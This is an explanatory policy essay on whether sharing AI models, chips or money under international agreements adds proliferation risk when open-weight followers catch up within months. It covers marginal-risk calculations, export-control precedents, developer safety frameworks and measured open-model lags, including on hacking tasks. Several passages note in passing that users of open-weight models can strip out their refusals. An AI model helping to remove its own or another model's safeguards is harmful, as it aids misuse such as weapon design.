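# Does sharing AI under an international agreement add to proliferation if capability spreads anyway?

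## What benefit sharing is, and why some think it adds little risk

Several proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would give member states AI models, chips, technical help or money if they accept limits on what they build. Policy researchers call this assistance benefit sharing. Critics fear that it leads to proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who did not have it. A common reply is that the capability will spread within a year or two with or without the agreement.

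Suppose that in January a leading company finishes a model that is unusually good at chemistry, programming and much else, and a member state receives a copy under an agreement. In October, a company outside the agreement releases a model of about the same ability for anyone to download for free. An opponent of the transfer will point out that the state had nine months with a tool it would otherwise have lacked. A supporter will answer that it had only nine months, and that from October on the transfer makes no difference to what the state or anybody else can do. They disagree about whether nine months is a long time, whether the free model matches the first one, and whether the agreement changed when the second company released its model.

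### Models, weights and followers

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. It is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which developers set through a costly process called training. Anyone with the file and enough suitable hardware can run the model.

A developer can offer such a model in two ways. With hosted access, the file stays on the developer's servers, and customers send in questions through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file itself. Anyone can then download, run and modify it, including by training away its refusals, and no one can recall it.

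A fast follower is a developer that reproduces a frontier capability soon after it first appears. It may work from published research or use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Unaided spread is the spread of capability that would happen without any sharing clause, mainly through open-weight releases, publications and fast followers. The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its arrival with a given follower or recipient. It is nine months in the case above.

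### Three things to share

The fullest survey of the subject, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. It defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes deliberate distribution from passive distribution by markets, and only deliberate distribution counts as benefit sharing. A company's ordinary sales of AI subscriptions in Kenya would therefore not count, but they would if a government paid for the subscriptions under a treaty.

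Dennis and colleagues sort the options by the stage of production at which the sharing happens. Sharing resources means passing on the computing power (compute), data, skilled people and information about training methods that go into building AI. Sharing access means opening up finished systems, through applications, APIs or freely downloadable models. Sharing financial proceeds means passing on some of the money made from AI. One example is the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal under which companies pledge in advance to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold. Another is a fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends out internationally. The danger varies a great deal across these options, since a cash transfer doesn't give anyone a model, while a shipment of chips lets the recipient train its own.

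*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a later framework from Oxford, makes safety part of the definition. It describes benefit sharing as fair distribution of AI's gains, and fair access to them, "under conditions of safety". It has three pillars: redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Under this definition, a transfer that spreads a dangerous capability is failed benefit sharing, while under GovAI's it is benefit sharing with a downside. GovAI's definition is more useful for asking about risk because it does not settle the answer by definition.

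The Oxford group's own recommendations reflect the tension between openness and safety. Ahead of the AI summit in India in February 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) urged signatories of the summit's declaration to commit to open-weight models, but also called for safeguards so that openness does not spread risks.

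### What agreements offer, and for what

People want benefit sharing for several reasons, including growth in poorer countries and those countries' wish to shape the technology for themselves. The reason most directly related to proliferation is diplomatic, since a state that leads in AI can offer access on the condition that other states join a safety regime. Dennis and colleagues compare this to the "grand bargains" of other fields. The usual model is "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology while containing its dangers.

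O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, adapts that offer to AI. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits (especially with members in the Global South), and work together to keep high-risk models out of the hands of non-members. Recipients could choose from options including subsidised access to deployed frontier models, help tailoring models to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training for local experts, and cash. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

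The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), by contrast, is mainly a ban on developing, transferring or possessing any AI system trained with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Members would also have to regulate systems between 10^21 and 10^24. The sharing clause, Article VII, is a single sentence in which members promise to work in good faith towards spreading the benefits of safe AI around the world. It does not specify any models, chips or funding. Because the ban covers transfer, any system that members shared would have to be below the cap.

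*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) describes a narrower trade. The United States would give allies monitored access to private frontier models, and in return the allies would act at home against the proliferation of weaponised AI. To keep its advantage, the provider could offer models one to three generations behind its best. Justen uses "power-sharing" only for transfers that change the balance of power between giver and receiver, which he says include the weights of frontier models.

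In other proposals, the benefit is permission to buy chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an "NPT for AI", named after the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Another draft treaty would presume approval for sales of AI chips within member states, but not for sales of the machines that make chips. The treaty's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* explains that chips typically last a few years, while a chip factory can keep producing them for many.

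Proposals for joint laboratories would share research results instead of tools. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a secure international institute alongside a global moratorium. Members would receive the institute's scientific discoveries once checks had found no safety risk in them, but could be excluded from the research itself. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals of this kind and judged benefit sharing and trade the most promising incentives for states to sign, ahead of joint research.

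### Redundant or risky

Dennis and colleagues list five challenges for benefit sharing, two of which concern proliferation. One is that sharing may be redundant. When they wrote, prices for using leading models were falling and each unit of computing power was yielding more capability. People in over 150 countries had downloaded Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, and similar models hundreds of millions of times. They observed that most of the world could already use free models near the frontier.

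The other challenge is that benefit sharing may increase risk. It could help more people misuse AI, for instance for surveillance or to design biological weapons. Oversight gets harder as more kinds of actor hold advanced systems, and some forms of release can't be undone. Extra developers at the frontier may also push one another to skimp on safety testing. Dennis and colleagues think the harm could in some cases outweigh the international benefits. Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, met the same difficulty in designing an international body to develop and distribute AI. Such a body would widen access to a technology with both civilian and military uses, which would contribute to its proliferation.

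The objection that sharing AI is useless and the objection that it is dangerous are in tension, because the benefit and the harm both depend on how much sooner a country gets a model. If the country would have had the model after nine months anyway, sharing gives nine months of extra use to its hospitals and software firms, and also to anyone there who wants to build a weapon. Both the benefit and the harm would be smaller if the wait were one month, and larger if it were five years. A critic who calls the same transfer useless and dangerous therefore needs to explain why the benefit and the harm would differ so much, as does an advocate who calls it transformative and harmless.

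The symmetry between benefit and risk is only rough, though. Dennis and colleagues estimate that a month of moderate use of one leading model cost about $18 in early 2025, roughly 9% of monthly GDP per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia. About a third of the world's people had no reliable internet connection. A small group with money and hardware can exploit a free model on the day it appears, while a rural health service may wait years. In such cases, paying for the health service's access could do a lot of good that unaided spread would not, and add little to what the small group can already do.

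### The argument in four premises

The argument that sharing adds little risk applies the observation about redundancy to harm. Added risk here means the expected harm with the sharing clause minus the expected harm without it. The argument needs four premises.

1. Followers reach a frontier capability within months, or a year or two, without help.
2. What they reach is as useful for harm as what the agreement would give.
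3. Having the capability earlier adds little harm.
4. The agreement leaves unaided spread as fast as it was before.

If other companies soon release something just as dangerous, the clause only gives the recipient the capability earlier, in January instead of October. Earlier access could still do harm, so the argument also requires that little goes wrong in those months. The comparison also assumes that the second company would release in October with or without the agreement. If the agreement delayed that release or brought it forward, October would be the wrong date to measure from.

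Each premise can fail separately. Followers may take longer to catch up than it appears. A freely available model may match the shared one on general tests but fall short on the few tasks that matter for a weapon. If the agreement grants only hosted access under the provider's safeguards, the freely available model may instead be the more dangerous of the two. Nine months could matter if defenders need that time to repair their software, or if it lets one state get ahead of a rival. And an agreement strong enough to bind the leading developers might well slow the spread of capability that the argument relies on to make sharing harmless.

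Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is modest. It concerns only how much risk sharing adds, so someone can accept it and still think AI is extremely dangerous. The argument also fits a one-off transfer of a single model or technology better than it fits standing access, because a state with standing access gets a new head start with every model. Standing access here means a continuing right to each new frontier system.

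### Who argues this way

People usually make only part of the argument, often in disputes unrelated to treaties. In July 2024, when Meta was giving its Llama models away, its head, Mark Zuckerberg, published an open letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He wrote that closing American models would not keep them from China, because a model fits on a thumb drive and is fairly easy to steal. He also argued that a model's danger should be judged by what it adds to the information anyone can find with a search engine. These are versions of the first two premises, applied to the models of 2024. O'Keefe, writing in the same month, also thought current models were of little use to someone planning a biological attack, though he expected that this might change. He cited a RAND exercise in which the models' answers were inconsistent, inaccurate or no better than the open internet.

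Advocates of chip exports make a similar argument. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told investors in May 2025 that China already had AI and that the open question was whether its market would run on American technology. The following month, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said Chinese developers were months, not years, behind. Zuckerberg and Huang both had a commercial interest in the argument's conclusion.

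Several people who want benefit sharing still resist the argument that it adds little risk. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme could let a state defect and keep the compute and model weights it had received. His plan also assumes that governments can limit the spread of AI that would happen without sharing. By his figures, the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, and he wants them to use that position to keep non-compliant states away from frontier AI. Justen lists misuse, faster development of dangerous AI by a defecting state, and new opportunities to steal model weights, and he notes that Atoms for Peace may have helped nuclear weapons to spread. Sastry and colleagues (2024) observe in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that it may be harder for states to coordinate on the responsible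 use of compute as more states acquire it. Releasing models for free download adds much less to that problem, because it doesn't supply chips.

Therejection of the view that sharing adds little risk is firmest among those who fear a single catastrophic breakthrough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) compares the creation of even one superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, by a state outside the treaty to a mass thermonuclear exchange. It would therefore deny non-members the chips and chip factories that could lead to one, and would let members run the riskier permitted activities only under international supervision. On this view, a nine-month head start could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

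## How to measure the risk that sharing adds

A nine-month head start does harm only if something goes wrong in those months that would not have gone wrong anyway. Measuring the risk that a sharing clause adds therefore requires comparing what would happen over several years with the clause and without it.

### The definition

The risk that sharing adds is the expected harm with sharing minus the expected harm without it. Expected harm weights each outcome by its probability, so a 1% chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people counts as ten deaths. The calculation needs a set period, such as ten years, and a list of everyone whose access the clause changes.

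That list should include the recipients and any group that might take the model from them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US rule on exports of chips and models, warns that exporting advanced models raises the risk of theft or diversion even when the buyer has passed vetting and is in an allied country with strong export controls. Thieves can copy stolen weights and send them anywhere at once. The list should also include people whom sharing makes safer, such as programmers who use the model to repair flaws in their country's software, and their entries in the sum are negative.

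In symbols, let t be the number of months since the capability first appeared at the frontier. Let hᵢ(t) be the harm per month to expect from actor i if it holds the capability at time t. The clause gives the actor the capability in month sᵢ, and unaided spread would give it the same capability in month Lᵢ, which is its lag. When sᵢ comes before Lᵢ,

added risk = Σᵢ ∫ hᵢ(t) dt, with t running from sᵢ to Lᵢ.

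The added risk is the sum of each actor's monthly harm over the months when it has the capability only because of the sharing clause. Earlier months don't count because the actor lacks the capability with or without the clause, and later months don't count because it has the capability either way.

This short form assumes two of the argument's four premises: that the version that arrives unaided is as useful for harm as the shared one, and that it arrives in the same month with or without the clause. If either is false, the two futures also differ after month Lᵢ, and we have to compare them in full.

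### An idea from the dispute over open models

Researchers call the risk that sharing adds "marginal risk", a concept they developed in the dispute over whether companies should publish model weights. An early policy brief by Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others urged people to compare open models with closed ones or with older technology, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI.

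Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned that advice into a procedure. An analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then gives evidence of the risk that open models add, estimates how easily new defences could meet it, and states the remaining assumptions and uncertainties. The group applied this procedure to seven published studies of misuse and judged six of them incomplete. Evidence that an open model gives accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, for instance, does not show added risk if the same information is on the public internet.

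Their own two analyses reached different conclusions. They judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers had used tools for this for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They found considerable added risk for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models made such pictures much easier for non-experts to produce than Photoshop did, users could remove the safeguards, and many of the models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone. Both conclusions concern the models of early 2024. The conclusion about software flaws also assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence won't change dramatically as models improve.

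The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by marginal risk, meaning how far a release raises or lowers a risk relative to existing alternatives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the comparison explicitly counterfactual, counting only the risk a release causes beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. There are no agreed numbers yet, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much counterfactual risk open models pose compared with closed ones.

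In the debate over open models, the baseline for measuring added risk is usually what people can already get. Under a treaty, someone might defend sharing a model in January because a free one will appear in October, but that baseline does not exist yet. Kapoor and colleagues allow hypothetical baselines, so the comparison is legitimate, but a forecast of October's model is weaker evidence than a model people can download and test.

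Their procedure also leaves out things a negotiator would need. It does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and it covers only dangers somebody has already thought of.

### Seven months out of ten years

Suppose, for illustration, that a capability takes seven months to reach a recipient without sharing. Under an agreement, the recipient would get it on the day it appears. The calculation covers 120 months.

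If the monthly harm is constant, the recipient causes 120 months' worth of harm with the clause and 113 without it. The clause accounts for 7/120 of the total, or about 6%.

If defences improve so that the monthly harm declines as e^(-t/6), it falls to 31% of its starting level after seven months and to 14% after a year. Starting from one unit of harm a month, the ten-year total is about 6 units, of which 6 × (1 - e^(-7/6)), or about 4.1, fall in the first seven months. The clause now accounts for about 69% of the total, and the recipient causes more than three times as much harm as it would have without the clause.

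Other lags and rates of decline give the following shares of the ten-year total, again only as illustrations.

| Monthly harm | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.5% | 6% | 15% |
| Declines as e^(-t/60) | 6% | 13% | 30% |
| Declines as e^(-t/24) | 12% | 25% | 53% |
| Declines as e^(-t/6) | 39% | 69% | 95% |

Sharing can therefore account for a large proportion of the total risk even when the capability would soon have spread anyway. A three-month head start adds proportionally more risk if the danger fades quickly than an eighteen-month head start does if the danger stays constant.

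These percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of different totals. If both cases start at one unit of harm a month, the clause adds 7 units when harm is constant and about 4 when it declines. If the ten-year totals are equal instead, at 120 units each, the clause adds 7 units when harm is constant and about 83 when it declines. Anyone who claims that sharing adds little harm should say whether they mean little as a share of the total or in lives and money.

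Premise 3, that having the capability earlier adds little harm, is mostly a claim about the shape of this curve. It is plausible if early months are no more dangerous than later ones, and more plausible if the danger grows, as it might if criminals need years to learn what a model can do for them. If monthly harm rises in proportion to t, the first seven months account for only about 0.3% of the ten-year total. Which shape is realistic depends largely on what defenders can do in the first months.

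The added risk also depends on why danger declines. In the example, danger falls with calendar time because defenders everywhere repair their systems, so an actor that gets the capability later faces better defences. Danger might instead fall the longer an actor has had the capability, perhaps because it has only a few workable plans and soon uses them up. In that case, a later start only delays the same attempts, and having the capability for seven extra months adds almost no risk over ten years.

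A provider can also reduce the added risk by waiting. If it shares the model in month four, only months four to seven count. The clause's share of the original total drops from 6% to 2.5% in the constant case and from 69% to about 20% in the declining one. Justen's proposal to offer allies models one to three generations old would work this way. Under these assumptions, sharing in month seven or later adds no risk, because the recipient would have the capability by then anyway.

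That result holds only if everyone knows the lag in advance. Suppose the lag is equally likely to be three months or eleven. The average is still seven, but sharing in month seven now has a 50% chance of giving the recipient a four-month head start. In the declining case, the clause adds an average of about 8% of the original total instead of zero. Allowing the transfer only after somebody has released a comparable free model would avoid this problem, if the parties judged comparability correctly. Measurement could also replace some of the guesswork. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, has recommended that federal officials monitor the capability gap between open and proprietary models.

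### One transfer or a continuing right

The example involves a single model, but a recipient with standing access stays seven months ahead of where it would be without help for as long as that access lasts.

If a new system appears every six months, about twenty will appear in ten years. After a one-off transfer, the recipient has a system it would otherwise lack for seven of those 120 months. With standing access, it always has such a system. If every system brings a new danger of the same size, standing access adds about twenty times as much harm as the single transfer. When danger declines as e^(-t/6), early access accounts for about 69% of the harm in both cases, so comparing the percentages misses the difference in total harm.

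Under the clause, the recipient is seven months ahead in each of the ten years. In any given month, standing access adds the difference between what an actor could do with the newest system and what it could do with one that is seven months older. If progress speeds up, that difference grows, even though the recipient is still only seven months ahead.

If the provider cuts off hosted access, the recipient returns to its unaided position at once. A recipient with copies of the weights keeps its advantage after sharing stops, until unaided spread catches up with the last system it received, which takes another seven months here.

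### Foreign availability

US export law has long included a version of the argument that buyers will get an item anyway. Under the doctrine of foreign availability, an exporter can ask the government to drop a control because buyers can get something similar from another country. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires that the similar item be available in fact, come from a source outside the United States, exist in sufficient quantity and be of comparable quality. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, says sufficient quantity means enough to make the control ineffective.

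These criteria require more than a general impression that a technology is spreading. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* (2007), an item is available in fact if the country makes it or can get it from a third country. It is of comparable quality if it resembles the controlled item in key characteristics, including function, technological approach, performance and ease of maintenance. Exporters have to support their claims with evidence, and the Bureau suggests product names, manufacturers' locations, photographs and brochures.

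The availability and quality tests match the first two premises of the argument about AI, except that the tests cover what a buyer can get now and the argument is about what the buyer will be able to get in a year. The quantity test matters little for a published model, since anyone can copy the file, but it matters a great deal for chips, because a rival supplier that makes 10,000 cannot replace an American shipment of a million.

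The procedures also deal with part of premise 4, that the agreement leaves unaided spread as fast as before. An item ordinarily does not count as available if buyers can get it only under licence from a country that runs its export controls in cooperation with the United States. If France makes the same machine but licenses it under the same policy, an American exporter cannot cite the French machine as evidence of availability. By the same logic, a member of an AI agreement should not justify a transfer by citing a model that another member has agreed to control.

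Officials have applied the doctrine to computers with mixed results. In July 1989 the Commerce Department lifted controls on selling mid-range personal computers to the Soviet bloc, after finding that buyers there could get similar machines elsewhere. The Defense Department objected. In the mid-1990s the government relaxed its controls on much more powerful computers, partly because a study it had commissioned described them as widely available and impossible to control. Congress's audit office reported in 1998 that the study lacked empirical evidence for this, and that subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales of such machines abroad. Much of the supply that seemed to make the controls pointless therefore came from American companies.

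The government set the doctrine aside for encryption. In Executive Order 13026 of November 1996, President Clinton determined that exporting encryption products could harm national security even where comparable products were, or appeared to be, available abroad. A possible reason is that American companies could build encryption into software that millions of people already used, reaching many who would never have looked for a foreign program. The government lifted most of these restrictions in January 2000, but the distinction between availability and use still matters for AI. A working service that a ministry's staff use every day, for good or ill, differs from a free model that the ministry could download and run.

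### Measuring a closed model against the best open one

The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 applied a similar test to models. It required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, initially those trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, even those above the threshold, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. Under the formula, the lag for such models had already run out, so exporting another one added nothing.

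The benchmark used computing effort as a proxy for danger, but lawyers described the details differently. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a model's power depended on the number of operations needed to train it. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the cut-off was the minimum number of operations needed to match the performance of the best open model. Suppose the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, but a more efficient developer could match it with 10^26. A closed model that took 2 × 10^26 would be exempt if the two training runs were compared directly, but would need a licence under Perkins Coie's version. Neither version measures whether the closed model is unusually good at, for example, designing pathogens, which matters more for added risk than the amount of computation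 used to train it.

ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that the exemption's threshold would also rise as developers published stronger models. By publishing a model's weights, one company anywhere in the world could therefore free every weaker closed model for export. The threshold would not come down again, because nobody can recall published weights.

For models above the open-weight benchmark, by contrast, the rule treated delay as useful. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that spreading advanced AI in stages would give people time to understand each generation's risks and develop safety measures before the strongest weights and largest chip clusters spread around the world. This implies that the early months are the dangerous ones. The rule added no restrictions on using models through applications or APIs. It also had no open-weight benchmark for chips, since chips can't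 be downloaded.

The benchmark was never properly tested. According to WilmerHale, the Bureau of Industry and Security believed that no existing model met the control's criteria, though it expected the most advanced models to meet them soon. In May 2025, two days before companies had to begin complying, the bureau announced that it was rescinding the Diffusion rule. It cited burdens on American companies and damage to relations with dozens of countries, neither of which is an objection to the open-weight test. Formal repeal has been slow. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a blog post, reports that the bureau submitted a final rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office, the Diffusion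 rule was still legally in effect as of 12 May 2026, although the Commerce Department was not enforcing it.

### Developers that watch their rivals

AI companies have written similar comparisons into their safety policies. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its required safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a system with the same dangerous capability and weaker protection. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's October 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a similar provision, which the company justified on the ground that it would add only a small amount of risk. Anthropic said that if it used the provision, it would also acknowledge the overall level of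 risk and press the US government to regulate.

The Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI has adopted the comparison for its releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which it wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, bases the precautions for a release on how far the model is from the best closed models. A model that exceeds them requires the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring. One at the same level requires standard tests and shared guidance, and one well below it requires only simplified tests and self-governance.

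OpenAI's condition concerns a rival that has released a dangerous capability with weak safeguards, whereas Tse and colleagues' lighter precautions apply when stronger closed models exist, even though the developers of those models may refuse dangerous requests and ban abusers. Suppose the best closed model can help design a weapon, but its developer reliably blocks such requests. A slightly weaker open model could then add a great deal of risk, because its users can remove the refusals. To address this, Tse and colleagues recommend lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones, and ask developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could get a model to do after modifying it.

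### When the baseline keeps rising

Judging each transfer only against the current level of risk can hide a large total increase. If each of twenty transfers raises the risk of some disaster by 5% over its previous level, together they multiply the risk by more than two and a half. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up in this way. Tse and colleagues ask developers to check periodically whether accumulated gains in capability have changed the right threshold for release.

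The parties to an agreement can partly answer this objection by assessing the clause as a whole. The baseline should be a world without any of the twenty transfers or their side effects. If a recipient's companies use the first shared model to build and publish one of their own, that publication results from the clause, so the baseline for the second transfer should not include it.

Fixing the baseline at the date of signature would be simpler, but it would overstate the risk the clause adds, because it would include any increase caused by outsiders' free releases, which refusing to share would not have prevented. Negotiators therefore need to track both the total risk, to judge whether the world can still cope, and the added risk, to judge how much the clause has contributed. If the total is already intolerable, it remains so even when the clause contributes little, and negotiators have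 reason to look for other remedies, such as limits on the outsiders' releases.

### When every supplier points to the others

A second difficulty is that several suppliers can use the same excuse. Suppose that company A would release a dangerous model openly in month 7 and company B in month 8, and that nobody else could do so before month 30. If only A holds back, the model spreads one month later, and if only B does, nothing changes. Each company can therefore say that its own release makes little or no difference, but if both held back, they would delay the spread by at least 23 months.

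The philosopher Jonathan Glover described this pattern in a 1975 paper on the excuse "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". He imagined a hundred bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concluded that if it takes a hundred acts to cause a noticeable harm, someone who commits one of them is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

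In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither killer made the victim worse off than he would otherwise have been, so neither act counts as harmful if each is judged alone. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. He defined the set by the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the example of the two companies, that group is A and B.

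The individual calculation correctly predicts what happens when one supplier refuses alone. If B's government forbids its release and A's does not, the world gains no time, and a government acting alone should take that into account. But the calculation is wrong for governments that are negotiating together, because they can decide about both releases at once. Their baseline should be the best outcome they could bring about jointly, which here is a delay until month 30. If a third company outside their control would release a similar model in month 9, the joint gain shrinks from 23 months to two, so the joint gain depends on which suppliers the agreement can include.

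The Shapley value, a method from game theory, can also divide responsibility between A and B without excusing both. It averages each party's contribution over every order in which the parties might act. Compared with both holding back, A's release brings the spread forward by 23 months if A is counted first, and by one month if B's release is taken as given, for an average of 12 months. B's release contributes 22 months if B is counted first and nothing if A's release is taken as given, for an average of 11. The two shares add up to the full 23 months. They don't predict what would happen if one company changed its mind, but under this method neither company can treat the other's release as inevitable when assigning responsibility.

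## How far followers trail the leading models, and how they catch up

The argument that sharing adds little risk assumes that followers reach a frontier capability without help within months, or a year or two. The evidence for this is good on general tests, where the best open-weight models have matched the best closed ones after three or four months on average. The lag is longer in hacking. In July 2026, British and American government testers also found that the leading American models often reached a level of hacking skill that the newest Chinese challenger never reached.

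### Measuring the lag

The lag is the time between the release of an open-weight model and that of the first closed model to score as high on the same test. A single test can be unrepresentative, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. When it repeated the analysis in May 2026, the average since January was four months. This lag equalled eight points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

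The most recent figures use a different index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts how many days each major open release since May 2024 trailed the leading models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 95 days behind. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it appeared on 1 December.

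These are lags on launch day, and each lag grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces the old one. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If every leading open model launched 64 days behind and was replaced after 90 days, the average lag over time would be 109 days.

Followers are further behind at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The estimate comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or taking a program apart to see how it works, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 of June 2026 did about as well as the best closed models of February. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as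 Anthropic's Opus 4.5 of November 2025. The institute trusts the simulated attacks less because it has fewer of them. It also thinks its set-up slightly underrates open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the same model in the same month. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar at hacking to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek's V4, released in April, about eight months behind the frontier.

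In October 2026, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applied an Epoch index made up only of hacking tests to Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found open models 5.7 months behind on 291 offensive hacking tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its work on the subject, shows a similar lag outside hacking, of about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture from photographs.

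The table adds a comparison across 17 benchmarks from 2026, nine of them public and eight private.

| Measurement | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, average since 2023 | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index, average since January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 | 2026 | about 8 months |
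| CAISI, GLM-5.2, all subjects | July 2026 | about 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, hacking | July 2026 | about 4 months |
| UK AISI, hacking, open models of early to mid-2025 | 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, hacking | 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Barry, hacking, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
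| Raschka, general index, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | November 2026 | 64 days |

Every estimate of the lag is under a year, as the premise requires. But nearly all of them concern the best open models, which are too large for ordinary computers. A government with a data centre can use these models as soon as they are released, while a small clinic or a lone criminal may have to wait for one that fits on a consumer graphics card. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models of that size matched the frontier's performance within a year.

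### Why the figures disagree

Followers tend to look better on public benchmarks than they are. Anyone can download the questions, so a developer may train its model on text that contains them or tune it on similar ones. Researchers call this contamination. Z.ai, for instance, placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April 2026, so Z.ai was claiming a lag of two months at most. CAISI tested the model on PortBench, its own private benchmark, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8, and did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which implies a lag of more than four months. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored 91%.

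Contamination may not explain all of that contrast. Once every good model answers 90% of a benchmark's questions correctly, the benchmark can no longer separate them, even if nobody has trained on it. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against comparing models from every period on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its era. An old test makes the lag look shorter than it is because the leaders' scores have no room left to rise.

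Private tests can err in the other direction. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on third-party servers, where a faulty set-up can lower scores. CAISI reduced this risk by running GLM-5.2 on servers it controlled and first reproducing Z.ai's own results on two public benchmarks. Poor hosting is therefore unlikely to explain GLM-5.2's wide gap on PortBench.

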